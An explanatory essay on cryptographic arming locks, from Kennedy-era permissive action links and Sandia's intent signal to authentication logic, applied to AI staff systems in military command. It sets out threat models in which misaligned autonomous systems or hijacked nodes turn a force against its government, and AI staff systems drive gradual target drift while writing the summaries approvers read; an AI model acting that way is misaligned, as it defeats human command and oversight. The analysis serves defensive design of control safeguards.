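# What cryptographic arming locks verify when AI systems sit in the chain of command

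## What an arming lock checks when it accepts a code

An arming lock is a device that keeps a weapon from arming or firing until it receives a valid code. The best-known examples are permissive action links (PALs), which the United States builds into many of its nuclear weapons. A weapon with a PAL stays inert without the right code, no matter who has it. Engineers can apply the same idea to any weapon that contains a processor, such as a drone or a conventional missile, by making the firing circuit wait for a cryptographic message.

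An AI staff system is software that does a military staff's work, such as analysing intelligence, proposing targets, drafting plans and passing orders. A system that helps prepare a strike may also request the arming code, relay it or, if someone has given it the secret, issue it. The lock's protection then depends on exactly what it checks.

People tend to confuse three claims about a strike. The first is that the code is valid, meaning that the weapon will accept it. The second is that an authorized human meant this release, of this weapon, at this time. The third is that the target is right, meaning that it is what the commander takes it for and that the commander has good and lawful reason to hit it. Any of these can be true while the others are false. If a thief enters a stolen code, the code is valid but no authorized human meant the release. If a commander orders a strike on a barracks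 that turns out to be a hospital, the commander meant the release and supplied a valid code, but the target is wrong. If the radio link garbles a digit, the weapon rejects the code even when the commander meant the release and chose the right target.

An arming lock tests only whether the code is valid. People and procedures have to establish the rest, before the code reaches the weapon.

An authorization is the coded message that permits a weapon to arm or a unit to fire. Authentication means checking that a message came from the holder of a particular secret and that nobody altered it on the way. The key holder is the person or machine that can produce a valid authorization, and the approver is the human who reviews a request and releases the authorization. The message that reaches the lock looks the same whether one officer fills both roles, the roles are separate, or the key holder is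 a machine.

### Permissive action links since 1962

President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe on 6 June 1962. His *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to procuring them for all nuclear weapons dispersed to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held the weapons. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out the options in a memorandum eight days earlier.

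Wiesner named four objectives that a "permissive link" might serve, in rising order of technical difficulty:

- to safeguard weapons against a single psychotic individual;
- to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
- to keep control against unauthorized use by American or allied forces in high tension or combat;
- to make sure that nobody could use a weapon after seizing it by force.

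He thought existing arrangements already gave at least partial protection against a psychotic individual. Full protection after a weapon was seized would need further development, because the weapon would have to destroy itself when someone interfered with the link.

For aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles, the Atomic Energy Commission recommended an electromechanical lock that had to receive a preset number before the weapon would work. For bombs that could not be fitted with this lock quickly, it proposed a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, a part the weapon needs to arm. Wiesner priced five programmes. The smallest cost $2.9 million and covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on quick alert. Kennedy chose the largest, which cost $23.4 million, covered every American nuclear weapon in the European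 theatre, and would finish in August 1964.

Wiesner wrote that any echelon of command could hold the numbers, including, if circumstances required it, the American custodial officer in the field. If that officer held them, the weapon would return to the state of readiness and control it had without a lock. The same hardware could therefore give a distant headquarters firm control over a weapon or almost none, depending on who had the numbers.

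Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist then at AT&T Labs, has compiled much of what is public about the later history. According to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), the military strongly opposed the locks at first. Officers resented the suggestion that the country could not trust them, and they feared that a lock might fail and leave a weapon useless when they needed it. The generals accepted the locks because they made it possible to place battlefield weapons near the front with less risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. Installation was still slow. Some American weapons in Greece or Turkey had no lock in 1974, and in 1981 half of the PALs were still mechanical combination locks.

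Bellovin found that recent PALs accept longer codes, of 6 or 12 digits, and that a weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong entries. Some codes arm a particular group of weapons, and others disarm a weapon, test the lock or change its key.

### What the odds of guessing leave out

Suppose a person who knows nothing about a six-digit code gets three tries before the lock shuts for good. (The real number of tries is not public.) There are one million possible codes, all equally likely if someone chose the code at random. The first guess succeeds with probability 1/1,000,000. The second guess matters only if the first one fails, which leaves 999,999 codes, so the chance that the second guess opens the lock is (999,999/1,000,000) × (1/999,999) = 1/1,000,000. The third guess adds the same amount, for a total of 3 in a million. With N equally likely codes, k different guesses succeed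 with probability k/N.

| Code length | PAL categories | Possible codes | Chance that three guesses succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | A, B | 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 6 digits | C, D | 1 million | 3 in a million |
| 12 digits | F | 1 trillion | 3 in a trillion |

These are the chances that the lock opens for somebody without the code, compared with a chance of 1 for somebody who has it. The lock is therefore about 333,000 times as likely to open for somebody who has the six-digit code as for somebody who is guessing, so an accepted code is very strong evidence that whoever entered it had it.

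A commander who intends the release and a clerk who believes his terminal is running a drill may both have the code. The lock opens with probability 1 for either of them, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and an accepted code doesn't help tell them apart. Lengthening the code from six digits to twelve raises the ratio between a code holder and a guesser from about 333,000 to about 333 billion, but the ratio between the commander and the clerk stays at 1 at any length. An accepted code also doesn't help tell a right target from a wrong one, because the target isn't part of the calculation.

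### The weapon, the launch vehicle and the launch order

People often use "PAL" for every kind of nuclear code. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, a note to a cryptography mailing list about a report that an American launch code had once been all zeros, drew a line that the report had blurred. A PAL is part of the weapon itself and sits behind the weapon's tamper-resistant barrier. A use control system regulates the launch vehicle, that is, the missile or the aircraft. (American military regulations also apply "use control" more broadly, to every measure that permits authorized use and hinders unauthorized use. Bellovin's sense is the narrower one.)

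When a warhead is separated from its missile, the use control system stays with the missile and the PAL stays with the warhead. Bombers also had two separate controls. When B-1 bombers stood nuclear alert, the PALs in their bombs were already unlocked before take-off, and a separate coded switch kept the crew from releasing the bombs until an authorization arrived. For decades, submarine missiles relied instead on procedures and the cooperation of many crew members, but the Navy had added a use control system by 1997. The intent signal is distinct from both devices. It is a fixed, non-secret pattern of events that a nuclear weapon uses to distinguish deliberate arming from an accident.

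The president carries codes that identify him but belong to neither lock. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), he identifies himself to officers at the Pentagon using unique codes on a card known as the "biscuit". He then transmits the launch order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, the headquarters that directs American nuclear forces. Either the secretary of defense or an officer in the National Military Command Center may confirm that the order came from the president. Brookings (2020) describes the same sequence but begins with a conference in which the president works out a response with the secretary of defense, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other advisers. The briefcase that accompanies the president, the "football", also contains authorization codes. Bellovin points out that it holds no PAL codes, which are stored in encrypted form at air bases.

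The order then travels to the crews through a network of separate ground, space and airborne systems. Some estimates put their number at 250, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The crews receive an Emergency Action Message, a short coded order. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers compare the code in the message with one from a sealed envelope, which they keep in a safe with two locks so that neither can open it alone. Strategic Command keeps a reliability figure for this stage. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), which takes the definition from an internal instruction of 2020, the figure is the probability that a crew with orders to commit a weapon will get a valid message and then carry out every step that the launch requires.

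At each of these stages, people check where a message came from. The confirming official checks that the president gave the order, and the missile crew checks that the message is genuine. Any evidence that the president understands and intends the strike, and that the target suits the situation, comes from the conference, where people hear his voice, question him and can object. None of that evidence is in the code, so a crew a thousand miles away has only the message.

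Bellovin reports that Soviet planners declined PAL technology when the United States offered it in 1971, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people", with the military, the KGB and a political officer sharing control. This arrangement gives several humans a chance to notice that an order makes no sense. Unlike a coded lock, it also depends on those humans staying loyal, awake and in place.

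### Whose misuse the locks were to prevent

Accounts differ somewhat on whom Kennedy's order was aimed at. Bellovin argued in his mailing-list note that PALs were meant to guard against physical capture and had "nothing to do with our own launch officers". Congress worried about weapons held by allies, some of whom it considered unstable, and the Soviet Union was alarmed that Germany might gain access to nuclear weapons. The Pentagon wanted battlefield weapons close to a West German border that it did not expect to hold. Bellovin also argued that Kennedy could never have persuaded Congress to accept a device whose stated purpose was to restrain American officers.

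The papers behind the order suggest a broader aim. In the White House memorandum, Wiesner listed preventing unauthorized use by "our own or allied military forces" among the objectives, and he judged that the equipment "would certainly deter unauthorized use by military forces holding the weapons". The National Security Archive, in a commentary that OpEdNews republished, also reads the order as a barrier to unauthorized use by American and other forces.

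Kennedy chose the widest of the five programmes, which suggests that allied custody was not the only worry. If it had been, one of the two programmes that Wiesner had priced at $8.1 million and $10.2 million would have been enough, since they covered weapons in allied hands but not those held by American units. But the choice also fits Bellovin's account, because an advancing enemy could capture an American unit's weapons as easily as a German unit's.

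Bellovin seems to be right about American launch officers, who sat in missile silos in the United States, because the 1962 order covered only weapons dispersed to NATO commands. The two accounts are closer than they look on troops in the field. Bellovin wrote in the same note that a junior officer might use a weapon out of desperation and that PALs solved this problem too. His slides from two months later list "rogue (or pressured) U.S. troops" among those whom PALs keep out, though they give the allies as the original motivation. The remaining dispute is whether restraining American troops was a purpose of the order or a welcome by-product. Wiesner's memorandum cannot settle this, because he wrote that he had not tried to meet any one objective and had instead looked at what the best available equipment could do.

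On either reading, the lock works against people who do not have the code, whether an enemy soldier who has overrun a depot, an allied pilot with orders from his own capital, or a frightened American lieutenant. If a headquarters sends the code to the lieutenant's unit, as Wiesner acknowledged it might have to, the lock no longer restrains him.

### Tags, signatures and counters

Jim Frazer, a retired chief cryptographer of the National Security Agency, said publicly that the 1962 order was the basis on which the agency invented public-key cryptography in the 1960s, and Gus Simmons of Sandia Laboratories agreed. In one declassified copy of the White House papers, censors removed the text on both sides of Wiesner's sentence about deterring unauthorized use. Bellovin wondered whether the need to authenticate an arming code had led the agency to digital signatures, but he found no conclusive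 evidence. He also found no sign of public-key methods in any PAL in service, though engineers built a prototype in the late 1980s that the government did not deploy.

How a PAL handles its code internally is secret, but the general method for authenticating a command is public, and a designer of a new arming lock would probably start from it. The command is a message m containing the weapon's identity, the action it should take, and a counter that increases with each message, such as (weapon 4471, ARM, 18). The exchange then runs as follows.

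1. The key holder computes a tag t = Tag(K, m), a short string that depends on every part of m and on a secret key K, and sends m and t together.
2. The lock, which has its own copy of K, computes Tag(K, m) from the message that arrived and compares the result with t. If they differ, it stays shut.
3. The lock compares the weapon number in m with its own number, and the counter with the last one it accepted. It opens only if the weapon numbers match and the counter is higher, and it then stores the new counter.

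The tag protects the message because nobody without K can compute the right tag for a message of their own choosing. If someone changes one digit of the weapon number, the old tag no longer matches. The counter prevents a recorded message from working a second time, which it otherwise would because its tag is still correct.

A signature does the same job with two keys instead of one. The commander's side signs with a private key, and the lock checks the signature with a public key that cannot produce signatures. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) observe in *Authentication in Distributed Systems* that with a shared key, anyone who can check a message can also send one. A message under a shared key therefore shows only that it came from one of the parties that have the key, and the arming lock is one of them. A signature shows that the message came from whoever has the private key.

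Two more points from the same paper apply to weapons. First, a signed message stays secure however it is handled. Even if an untrustworthy machine stores and forwards it, the final recipient can be as sure of its source as the first. An authorization can therefore pass through any number of human or machine relays, which neither weaken nor strengthen it. Second, Lampson and colleagues want a system to be "fail-secure", meaning that a fault in an untrusted part may deny access that the system should have granted but never grants access that it should have denied. That preference is easy to accept for a file server, but the generals of 1962 disliked it for nuclear weapons because they considered it a serious failure if a weapon did not arm on a genuine order.

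### From the key to the commander

A correct tag shows that something with access to K produced the message. Commanders and lawyers want to be able to make the stronger claim that the commander gave the order. Lampson and colleagues worked out how to get from the first claim to the second. They wrote about networked computers that share files, but their logic applies unchanged to an arming lock.

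The logic deals in principals, which are sources of statements. A person can be a principal, and so can a machine, a group, a program or a cryptographic key. "A says s" is a formal expression, and it applies to keys as readily as to people. The central relation is "speaks for": A speaks for B if, whenever A says something, we may believe that B says the same thing. Lampson and colleagues write this as A ⇒ B and derive the rule

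(A ⇒ B) implies ((A says s) implies (B says s)).

Put the key K in the place of A, the commander in the place of B, and "arm" in the place of s. The reasoning built into the lock is then:

1. K says "arm". (The tag is correct.)
2. K ⇒ Commander. (The key speaks for the commander.)
3. Therefore Commander says "arm". (By the rule.)

Since the commander is on the list of those entitled to arm the weapon, the weapon arms.

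For each message, the lock verifies by computation that K says "arm". It never verifies that K speaks for the commander, and instead relies on a statement to that effect that someone put into the lock when they loaded the key. Lampson and colleagues note that there is no direct path from a person to a program, and that whatever a person tells a machine must come over some channel, such as a keyboard, a wire or a key. Any lock therefore receives only what arrives on the channel, and the link from the channel to the person has to come from outside.

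"Authentication in Distributed Systems: Theory and Practice" asks why anyone should believe that a channel C speaks for A (written C ⇒ A), and answers, "Only because A, or someone who speaks for A, tells us so." If the commander announces, over a channel the lock already accepts, that a new key now speaks for him, the lock can accept the new key on that basis. The paper calls this step a handoff. But the older channel also had to be introduced, and the chain of introductions starts with a technician who loaded the first key at a depot, and with an assumption that the right people have kept it secret since then. In one case of this kind in the system it describes, the paper acknowledges that the assumption cannot be proved, because it depends on the strength of the encryption and on prudent behaviour by both parties.

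Even a sound derivation of "the commander says arm" does not prove that the commander gave the order. In this logic, "A says s" means that we can proceed as though A had uttered s, although A, in the paper's words, "may not be present and may never have seen s". The derivation therefore permits the lock to act as if the commander had spoken, even if the commander was asleep.

Several features of the logic allow something other than the commander to use the commander's key. One is the handoff rule, which lets a principal authorize any other principal to speak for it and doesn't require the other to be human. If a commander loads his key into a program so that it can answer faster, the program becomes a key holder. The lock receives no message about the change, so the three lines of reasoning above proceed as before.

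The paper also distinguishes saying from quoting. If A quotes B as saying s, B may not have said it, since A could be mistaken or lying. A lock could in principle receive messages in the form "the staff system reports that the commander says arm", and its designers could decide how far to trust such reports. But if the staff system signs with the commander's own key, the lock cannot distinguish the system's report from the commander's own statement.

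The link between key and commander can also become outdated, because a commander may fall ill or lose the post, or a thief may copy the key. Lampson and colleagues give each such link a lifetime and renew it from its source, though they note that such a source is hard to make both highly secure and highly available. A lock on a weapon in a forest, with no connection to its headquarters, cannot renew the link, so its information about who speaks for whom is as old as its last change of key.

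Requiring two keys helps with some of this. In the logic, A and B jointly say s only if both of them say it, so a lock that requires two signatures will not open for one stolen key or one rogue officer. The rule then depends on two links instead of one, and the lock tests neither. If the same program has access to both keys, or if both officers sign whatever the same program presents to them, two signatures may be little better evidence of human intention than one.

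### AI staff systems and drift

American law on nuclear weapons treats the authenticity of an order and human control over it as separate requirements. According to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*, Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025 wrote into law the policy of keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. The same section bars work on artificial intelligence from undermining the authentication of command communications. A force could meet the authentication requirement and still violate the one on human control, for instance by letting software with a genuine key send valid messages on its own.

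That would be a single, visible breach. Drift is a slower failure that is harder to pinpoint, in which a force's actions gradually depart from what its human commanders want. Every step may be formally authorized, and drift can happen without anyone stealing a key or forging a message.

Suppose a commander wants to cut off the fuel supply of one enemy front. In the first week, the AI staff system proposes attacks on depots that serve only that front. By the third week, it is proposing depots that also serve a nearby town. By the sixth, it is proposing the roads to those depots, and then the workshops along the roads. Each request resembles the one before, and the approver releases an authorization for each. Every message carries a correct tag, the right weapon number and a fresh counter, so the locks record a few dozen valid authorizations and no errors, even though the force is now attacking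 targets the commander would have refused on the first day.

If the approver in such a sequence compares each request only with the last one and allows any change smaller than e, then n requests can move the force up to n × e from where it began. An approver who compared each request with the commander's original instruction could catch this, and so could a commander who reviewed the whole series. A lock that compares a tag, a weapon number and a counter does not measure the size of the change. Human staffs have drifted in this way without any software. An AI staff system changes how many steps fit into a week, and it may also produce the requests, the summaries the approver reads and the record the commander would consult to find out what had changed.

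## The case that locks keep armed force under human command

Drift takes weeks, but an automated force could also fail within minutes if somebody seizes the top of the chain of command and every machine below carries out their orders. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, describes this danger and looks to nuclear practice for remedies. His argument is the best reason to expect arming locks to matter more as machines replace soldiers, because a lock on the weapon can still check an order when the people who used to check it are gone. The argument needs a way to make a weapon wait for an input that only humans supply, and nuclear engineers have worked one out.

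### Orders that nobody can refuse

An army acts together because people at each level carry out orders from the level above, turning broad orders into specific ones. Torges points out that the same people limit the damage when something goes wrong at the top. A unit can question an order that doesn't fit what it sees on the ground. Officers can delay a reckless command, and soldiers can refuse one that is manifestly unlawful. These occasions are rare and the room for judgement is narrow, but a corrupted order doesn't spread automatically from the officer who issues it to everyone below.

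Machines can remove this protection one layer at a time. Torges begins with the "loyal wingman", in which one crewed aircraft directs a handful of autonomous drones, such as the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The drones replace human wingmen, who could have hesitated or refused. In the next layer up, the human only gives a drone mothership an objective, such as suppressing the air defences in a sector, and the mothership works out the individual manoeuvres and engagements for a whole swarm. In principle, a military could keep adding machines above the mothership until a single human commanded a fully autonomous force. Such a force would be very fast and coherent, and a corrupted order would pass down through it without resistance.

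Replacing people with machines that execute every order in the right format removes the chance that someone will refuse an illegal one. Suppose, for illustration, that an illegal order needs the cooperation of 300 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing. The chance that all 300 obey is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If machines replace all of them, it is 100%. Real soldiers don't decide independently, however. If the 300 follow the lead of ten officers, the chance that everyone obeys is 0.99^10, or about 90%. Human refusal can therefore be a strong or weak safeguard, depending on how independently people decide.

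The danger also starts well before the last human is removed from the chain of command. Torges argues that it depends on how few nodes control a decisive share of the force, where a node is a person or machine that receives orders and passes them on. By default, that number falls each time a machine replaces a human. He names three kinds of actor who could exploit this concentration. Foreign adversaries could hack a node that controls much of the network. Insiders, in the extreme case only the people at the very top, could use it to stage a coup. The autonomous systems themselves could make catastrophic mistakes, or could be misaligned (pursuing aims their makers did not intend) and use their position against the government.

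Other Forethought work focuses on insiders. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that weapons and robots which fully replace soldiers could obey one person or a small group, and that a powerful head of state could push for military AI systems to put his commands first despite legal limits on paper. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* extends the concern to intelligence, surveillance and law enforcement, where officials can also refuse or delay unlawful orders as long as they still have the jobs. Outside checks are weak there too, because contracts often forbid AI companies to retain any data from government use, and legislatures often lack the access and expertise to investigate for themselves.

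A government could avoid this by not building such a force. Torges doubts that governments will hold back, because the concentration is a by-product of seeking more capability at lower cost. Autonomous systems don't tire, and once an adversary has automated, a government may have to do the same. This is a forecast, and his present-day examples come from the bottom of the hierarchy, where a handful of drones follow one pilot. The forecast explains why he looks for safeguards that would work in a force that has already automated.

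### Three safeguards from nuclear command

Nuclear forces already put overwhelming power under the control of a handful of people. Torges sorts the safeguards that nuclear states developed in response into three types:

- **Integrity of command** means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Cryptographic authentication serves this end, and so does hardening the systems that convey authority.
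- **Containment** means that one compromised node leads to a partial catastrophe and not a total one. Designers limit how much of the force any node can reach, and they avoid a vulnerability that the whole force shares.
- **Soundness of command** means that something checks the orders given at the top. Either more than one party has to commit the force, or those further down refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality.

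Cryptography contributes most to integrity. Suppose a hacker takes full control of a mothership that directs 200 drones, and each drone has an arming lock that accepts only messages signed with a private key at headquarters. The mothership relays signed messages but doesn't have the key. The hacker can crash the drones or fly them in circles, but he can't arm any of them with an order of his own. As Lampson and colleagues point out, a signed message is as trustworthy after passing through an untrusted machine as before, so the hacker has to get to the key holder to issue a valid order, however many relays he controls.

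A lock is better than a soldier at rejecting forged orders, because a tired lieutenant may believe a convincing voice on the radio, while the lock's calculation gives the same result at any hour. The one option left to the mothership's hacker is to wait until headquarters arms the drones for a genuine mission and then steer them somewhere else. A lock that checks only the weapon, the action and the counter won't prevent that.

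Containment can use the same cryptography with more keys. Bellovin found that some PAL codes already arm only a particular group of weapons. Suppose a force has a single key, and an adversary has a 10% chance of stealing it in a war. The chance of losing the whole force is then 10%. If the force is split into four equal groups, each with its own key and an independent 10% chance of that key being stolen, the chance of losing all four is 0.1 to the fourth power, or 1 in 10,000. The chance of losing at least one group rises to about 34%, because the adversary has four keys to try to steal. The average loss is a tenth of the force in both cases. Splitting the keys therefore makes total loss much less likely and partial loss more likely, which is worthwhile if losing control of a quarter of the force isn't enough to bring down a government or lose a war.

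That calculation assumes that the four thefts are independent. If all four key holders run the same software and it has a flaw, one successful attack can take every key, and the chance of losing all four goes back to 10%. Containment therefore depends on heeding Torges's warning about shared vulnerabilities. This is a problem for AI, since a military that buys one model for all its headquarters gives them all the same weaknesses.

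Integrity and containment do little to stop a genuine order from a commander who wants to stage a coup, because he has the key and, if he is at the top, can reach every group. Soundness of command is meant for this case. Engineers can build a lock that requires two signatures, and a country could give the second key to somebody outside the commander's control. The difficulty is political, because the commander typically has to agree before anyone can introduce soundness. Torges expects commanders to want integrity and containment, which protect their control of the force from hackers and misaligned systems, but to resist soundness because it constrains them.

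The history of PALs supports him, but it also shows that whether a safeguard protects or limits a commander's control depends on the commander's place in the hierarchy. Kennedy saw a lock in Europe as a way to make sure that the force acted only on his orders, while the generals who resisted it saw it as a constraint. Those who issue the codes support integrity more strongly than those who must wait for them. A heavily automated force would have fewer officers in the middle of the hierarchy to object, so locks might be easier to introduce there than they were in 1962.

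Torges's other route to soundness is refusal further down the chain of command, which would have to come from machines once they fill the lower ranks. Designers could train an autonomous system to refuse illegal orders. Davidson (2026) argues in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* that how designers turn the law into working rules then becomes critical, and that legal orders can also produce intolerable outcomes. His hard cases include a compromised human authority and an unclear chain of command. Authentication helps little in either case. A compromised general's signature is still valid, and if two rival headquarters both claim to be lawful, a lock can only check their orders against the keys a technician loaded earlier.

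### How the intent signal works

Everything so far assumes that a human deliberately sent the code to the lock. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, spent two decades on the closely related problem of how a weapon can distinguish deliberate human input from anything else that might happen to its wiring, such as a crash, a fire or a short circuit. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1992) explains their solution, the intent signal.

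Accidents produce stray electricity, and engineers can't practically keep all of it away from the lines that operate a weapon's safety switches. So they chose a switch, called a stronglink, that stray electricity almost never operates. This rugged device keeps energy away from the parts that could cause a detonation, and it moves to its enabled position only after receiving a particular sequence of events. Each event is a single input of one of two types, which Spray and Cooper label A and B.

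1. The input device sends one event, an A or a B, into the communication channel.
2. The channel carries the event to the stronglink. The channel can be a wire, a digital link, an optical line or even a stiff cable that somebody pushes or pulls.
3. A mechanism in the stronglink, the discriminator, compares the event with the next one in the required pattern. In a typical design, steel teeth represent the pattern.
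4. If the event is right, the discriminator advances by one position and waits. If it is wrong, the discriminator locks in a safe condition.
5. When the last event in the pattern has arrived correctly, the stronglink is enabled. This permits prearming, an early step towards detonation.

Spray and Cooper compare the process to a maze in which the traveller chooses between two directions at every junction and can never turn back, so one wrong turn leads to a dead end. Some inputs, such as a pulse too weak to register, count as neither A nor B. The discriminator doesn't move for these "non-events", however many an accident produces between real events, so the designers give them no credit for safety.

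Suppose that an accident produces As and Bs at random, like a fair coin. The first event is right with probability 1/2, so half of all such accidents lock the weapon safe immediately. The chance of getting through ten events is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. With a pattern of 24 events, it is

(1/2)^24 = 1/16,777,216.

Locking on the first wrong event limits an accident to a single attempt at the correct sequence. A discriminator that allowed repeated attempts would be much less safe, because even a very unlikely sequence eventually turns up if a source runs for long enough.

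The pattern's odds are only part of the weapon's safety. *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety* (Brewer, 2009), a presentation by a Sandia engineer, gives the usual limits on the chance of an unintended nuclear detonation. The chance must be 1 in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below 1 in a million for each exposure to abnormal conditions such as a fire. Designers can reach the second figure with two safety subsystems, each with its own pattern. Each subsystem must fail in no more than 1 in 1,000 accidents, since 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 is 1 in a million.

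The multiplication is valid only if the two subsystems fail independently. If a fire that defeats the first has a 1 in 10 chance of defeating the second, the true figure is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times worse than the requirement. Brewer therefore recommends making the subsystems differ in as many ways as possible, including their materials, position in the weapon, the type of energy that operates them and the teams that design them.

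### Why the pattern has to suit the worst accident

In an accident, the order of the wires in a cable, the materials, the layout of a circuit board and the software in a computer all make some faults more likely than others. Spray and Cooper call these tendencies "unknown and unknowable", because testing every part of a weapon system in every kind of crash would cost far too much. They insist that the tendencies can't be assumed to be random just because they are unknown, and they design the pattern so that its safety doesn't depend on what the tendencies are.

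Consider a bad pattern of 23 As followed by one B. A fair coin produces it with probability 1 in 16,777,216, the same as any other pattern of 24. But a damaged circuit might produce an A 23 times out of 24. The chance of the pattern is then

(23/24)^23 × (1/24) ≈ 0.016,

or about 1 in 64. The bias has made the dangerous sequence some 260,000 times as likely.

If a pattern has a events of type A and b events of type B, an accident that produces A with probability p generates the pattern with probability p^a × (1 − p)^b. This probability is highest when p equals a/(a + b), the proportion of A events in the pattern. For a pattern with twelve of each, the highest probability is 1 in 16,777,216, when p is 1/2. Any bias toward A or B lowers it. An accident that produces A 70% of the time, for example, generates the balanced pattern with a probability of about 1 in 136 million. The designers don't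 need to know the bias, because balancing the pattern makes an unbiased accident the worst case.

The pattern needs more than equal numbers of As and Bs, because ABABAB... also has twelve of each. Spray and Cooper imagine a live wire swinging between two others, one that produces an A and one that produces a B. If it touches them in turn and the first event is right, all the others are certain to be right too. Designers therefore also make the four possible pairs (A after A, B after A, A after B, B after B) as equally common as possible, so that a tendency to repeat or alternate doesn't make an accident more likely to produce the pattern.

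The same kind of calculation covers this case. Let AA stand for the number of times an A follows an A in the pattern, AB for the number of times a B follows an A, and so on, and let P(B|A) be the probability that the accident produces a B straight after an A. The chance of the whole pattern, leaving out the first event, is

P(A|A)^AA × P(B|A)^AB × P(A|B)^BA × P(B|B)^BB.

Again, the worst accident is the one whose tendencies match the pattern. Spray and Cooper's example of a good pattern has six AA pairs, six AB, five BA and six BB. (24 events make 23 pairs, so the four types can't be equally common.) The worst accident has P(A|A) = P(B|A) = 6/12, P(A|B) = 5/11 and P(B|B) = 6/11, and the formula gives about 1 in 8 million. Including the first event roughly halves that to 1 in 16 million, very close to the fair-coin figure. The same formula gives 1 for the alternating pattern.

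An event in an accident may also depend on events further back than the one just before it, and here Spray and Cooper rely on engineering experience. Natural processes tend to continue, so a pattern may have no more than four events of the same type in a row. They also tend to be regular, so the number of single As should differ from the number of single Bs, the number of paired As from the number of paired Bs, and so on. Designers keep repeated strings short, even when the repeat is reversed or has its As and Bs swapped, and they check the result for rhythms and symmetries that the numerical rules don't exclude. Brewer prints a sample pattern that follows these rules. It starts with a single A and alternates between runs of As and Bs, with lengths of 1, 4, 3, 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 1, 1, 2 and 1. It has twelve events of each type and the same pair counts as the 1992 example, with two single As against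 three single Bs, and two pairs of As against one pair of Bs.

Spray and Cooper use their formula to compare patterns, and they warn that real threats may be worse than it suggests, because an accident could have a regularity that the design rules don't cover. The 1 in 16,777,216 chance applies to random sources. The design rules give good reasons to think that most other accidents are no more likely to produce the right pattern, but they don't prove it for all of them.

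### A pattern that need not be secret

Spray and Cooper note that the pattern is usually fixed and unclassified. It helps to prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident such as a fire, and publishing it doesn't change the chance that burning insulation will produce the right 24 events. A PAL code, however, protects the weapon only while it is secret, so somebody has to replace it after a leak.

Because its pattern is not secret, the intent signal offers no protection against anyone who knows the pattern and can reach the input. A saboteur or a computer program can send it as well as a bomber crew can. The correct pattern shows that some source supplied all 24 events in order, which an accident almost never does. It does not show who the source was, whether they had authority, or why they wanted the weapon armed. A weapon therefore also needs a PAL to stop unauthorized people from arming it.

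An AI staff system shares features of both dangers that these two devices were designed for. Its behaviour is partly unknown and unknowable, like that of a burning circuit board, because its makers can't test it in every situation it will meet. But it can also read a published pattern and send it on purpose, so a non-secret signal won't stop software that has access to the channel. To keep such a system from arming a weapon, an engineer needs a code that is secret, as in a PAL, and that exists nowhere in the machinery, as Sandia's designers required for the intent signal.

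### Keeping the code out of the machine

Brewer asked how a crew should supply the pattern to a weapon while keeping its source as independent of the machinery as possible. Two people could each enter the 24 events for one subsystem, or one person could enter all 48. Or the crew could enter a little information and have a computer generate most of the pattern from it.

Brewer gave two rules. First, the machinery should receive the pattern only when an operation requires it, and should store neither the pattern nor an algorithm that could produce it. Second, at least two distinct human actions should be necessary. By a human action he meant one that comes from human intellect, will and fine motor skill, and that carries the pattern past several barriers between its source and the weapon's safety devices. He described three kinds of separation. The pattern should have as little functional connection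 as possible to any part of the weapon system. The machinery should be exposed to the pattern as briefly as possible, with the events spread out. Physical distance or solid barriers should also separate the pattern from the weapon.

He also proposed testing for hidden storage by asking which parts of the system would need modification if the pattern changed. The stronglink would, because its steel teeth represent the pattern. If a flight computer would need an update too, then it also stores the pattern, even if the drawings show otherwise.

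The rule against storing the pattern protects the figure of 1 in 16,777,216, which assumes that an accident would have to produce 24 separate events correctly. If a computer on the aircraft stores the pattern, an accident only has to trigger the routine that sends it. The problem is similar if the computer generates the pattern from a short input. If the crew enters four two-valued digits, for example, a random fault has a 1 in 16 chance of producing a valid input. Spray and Cooper write that engineers can leave the channel out of their accident analysis only if no part of it stores the pattern in advance or holds several events at once. Each message should give only the direction for the next step in the maze, not a "road map".

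For anyone worried about AI, the most attractive feature of this approach is that it removes the need to prove that a complex system will behave well. The designers of the intent signal made detonation independent of how an aircraft's wires and computers behaved in a fire, so they did not have to verify every part. A military could treat an AI staff system the same way. It could let the system analyse, plan and recommend without proving that its aims are sound, as long as it made sure the system never had what the weapon needs to arm.

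Suppose each of a lock's codes is too long to guess and works only once, and no machine stores it or can derive it except those held by the people who use it. If the lock then opens, a human must have supplied the code. Neither a misaligned system nor a hacker who controls every computer in the network can arm the weapon without help from someone who has the code. Of Torges's three actors, only the insider who legitimately has the code can open the lock, and if it needs codes from two people, he must find an accomplice or deceive a colleague. The strongest case for arming locks rests on this guarantee, which holds however capable the software becomes, as long as the cryptography and hardware are sound and the humans keep the code to themselves.

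These conditions are harder to meet with modern cryptography than with a sheet of paper. The lock has to check a code without containing it. A tag made with a shared key fails this test because the lock and the computer that makes the tag both hold the key. A lock can instead store a hash of each code, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the code and hard to reverse. The code must then be long. If somebody extracted the hash from a captured weapon, a computer trying a billion codes a second would run through every 12-digit code in under 17 minutes. With 25 digits it would need about 300 million years. An officer can type in 25 digits from a sealed card, but he can't do it for every drone in a swarm of a thousand.

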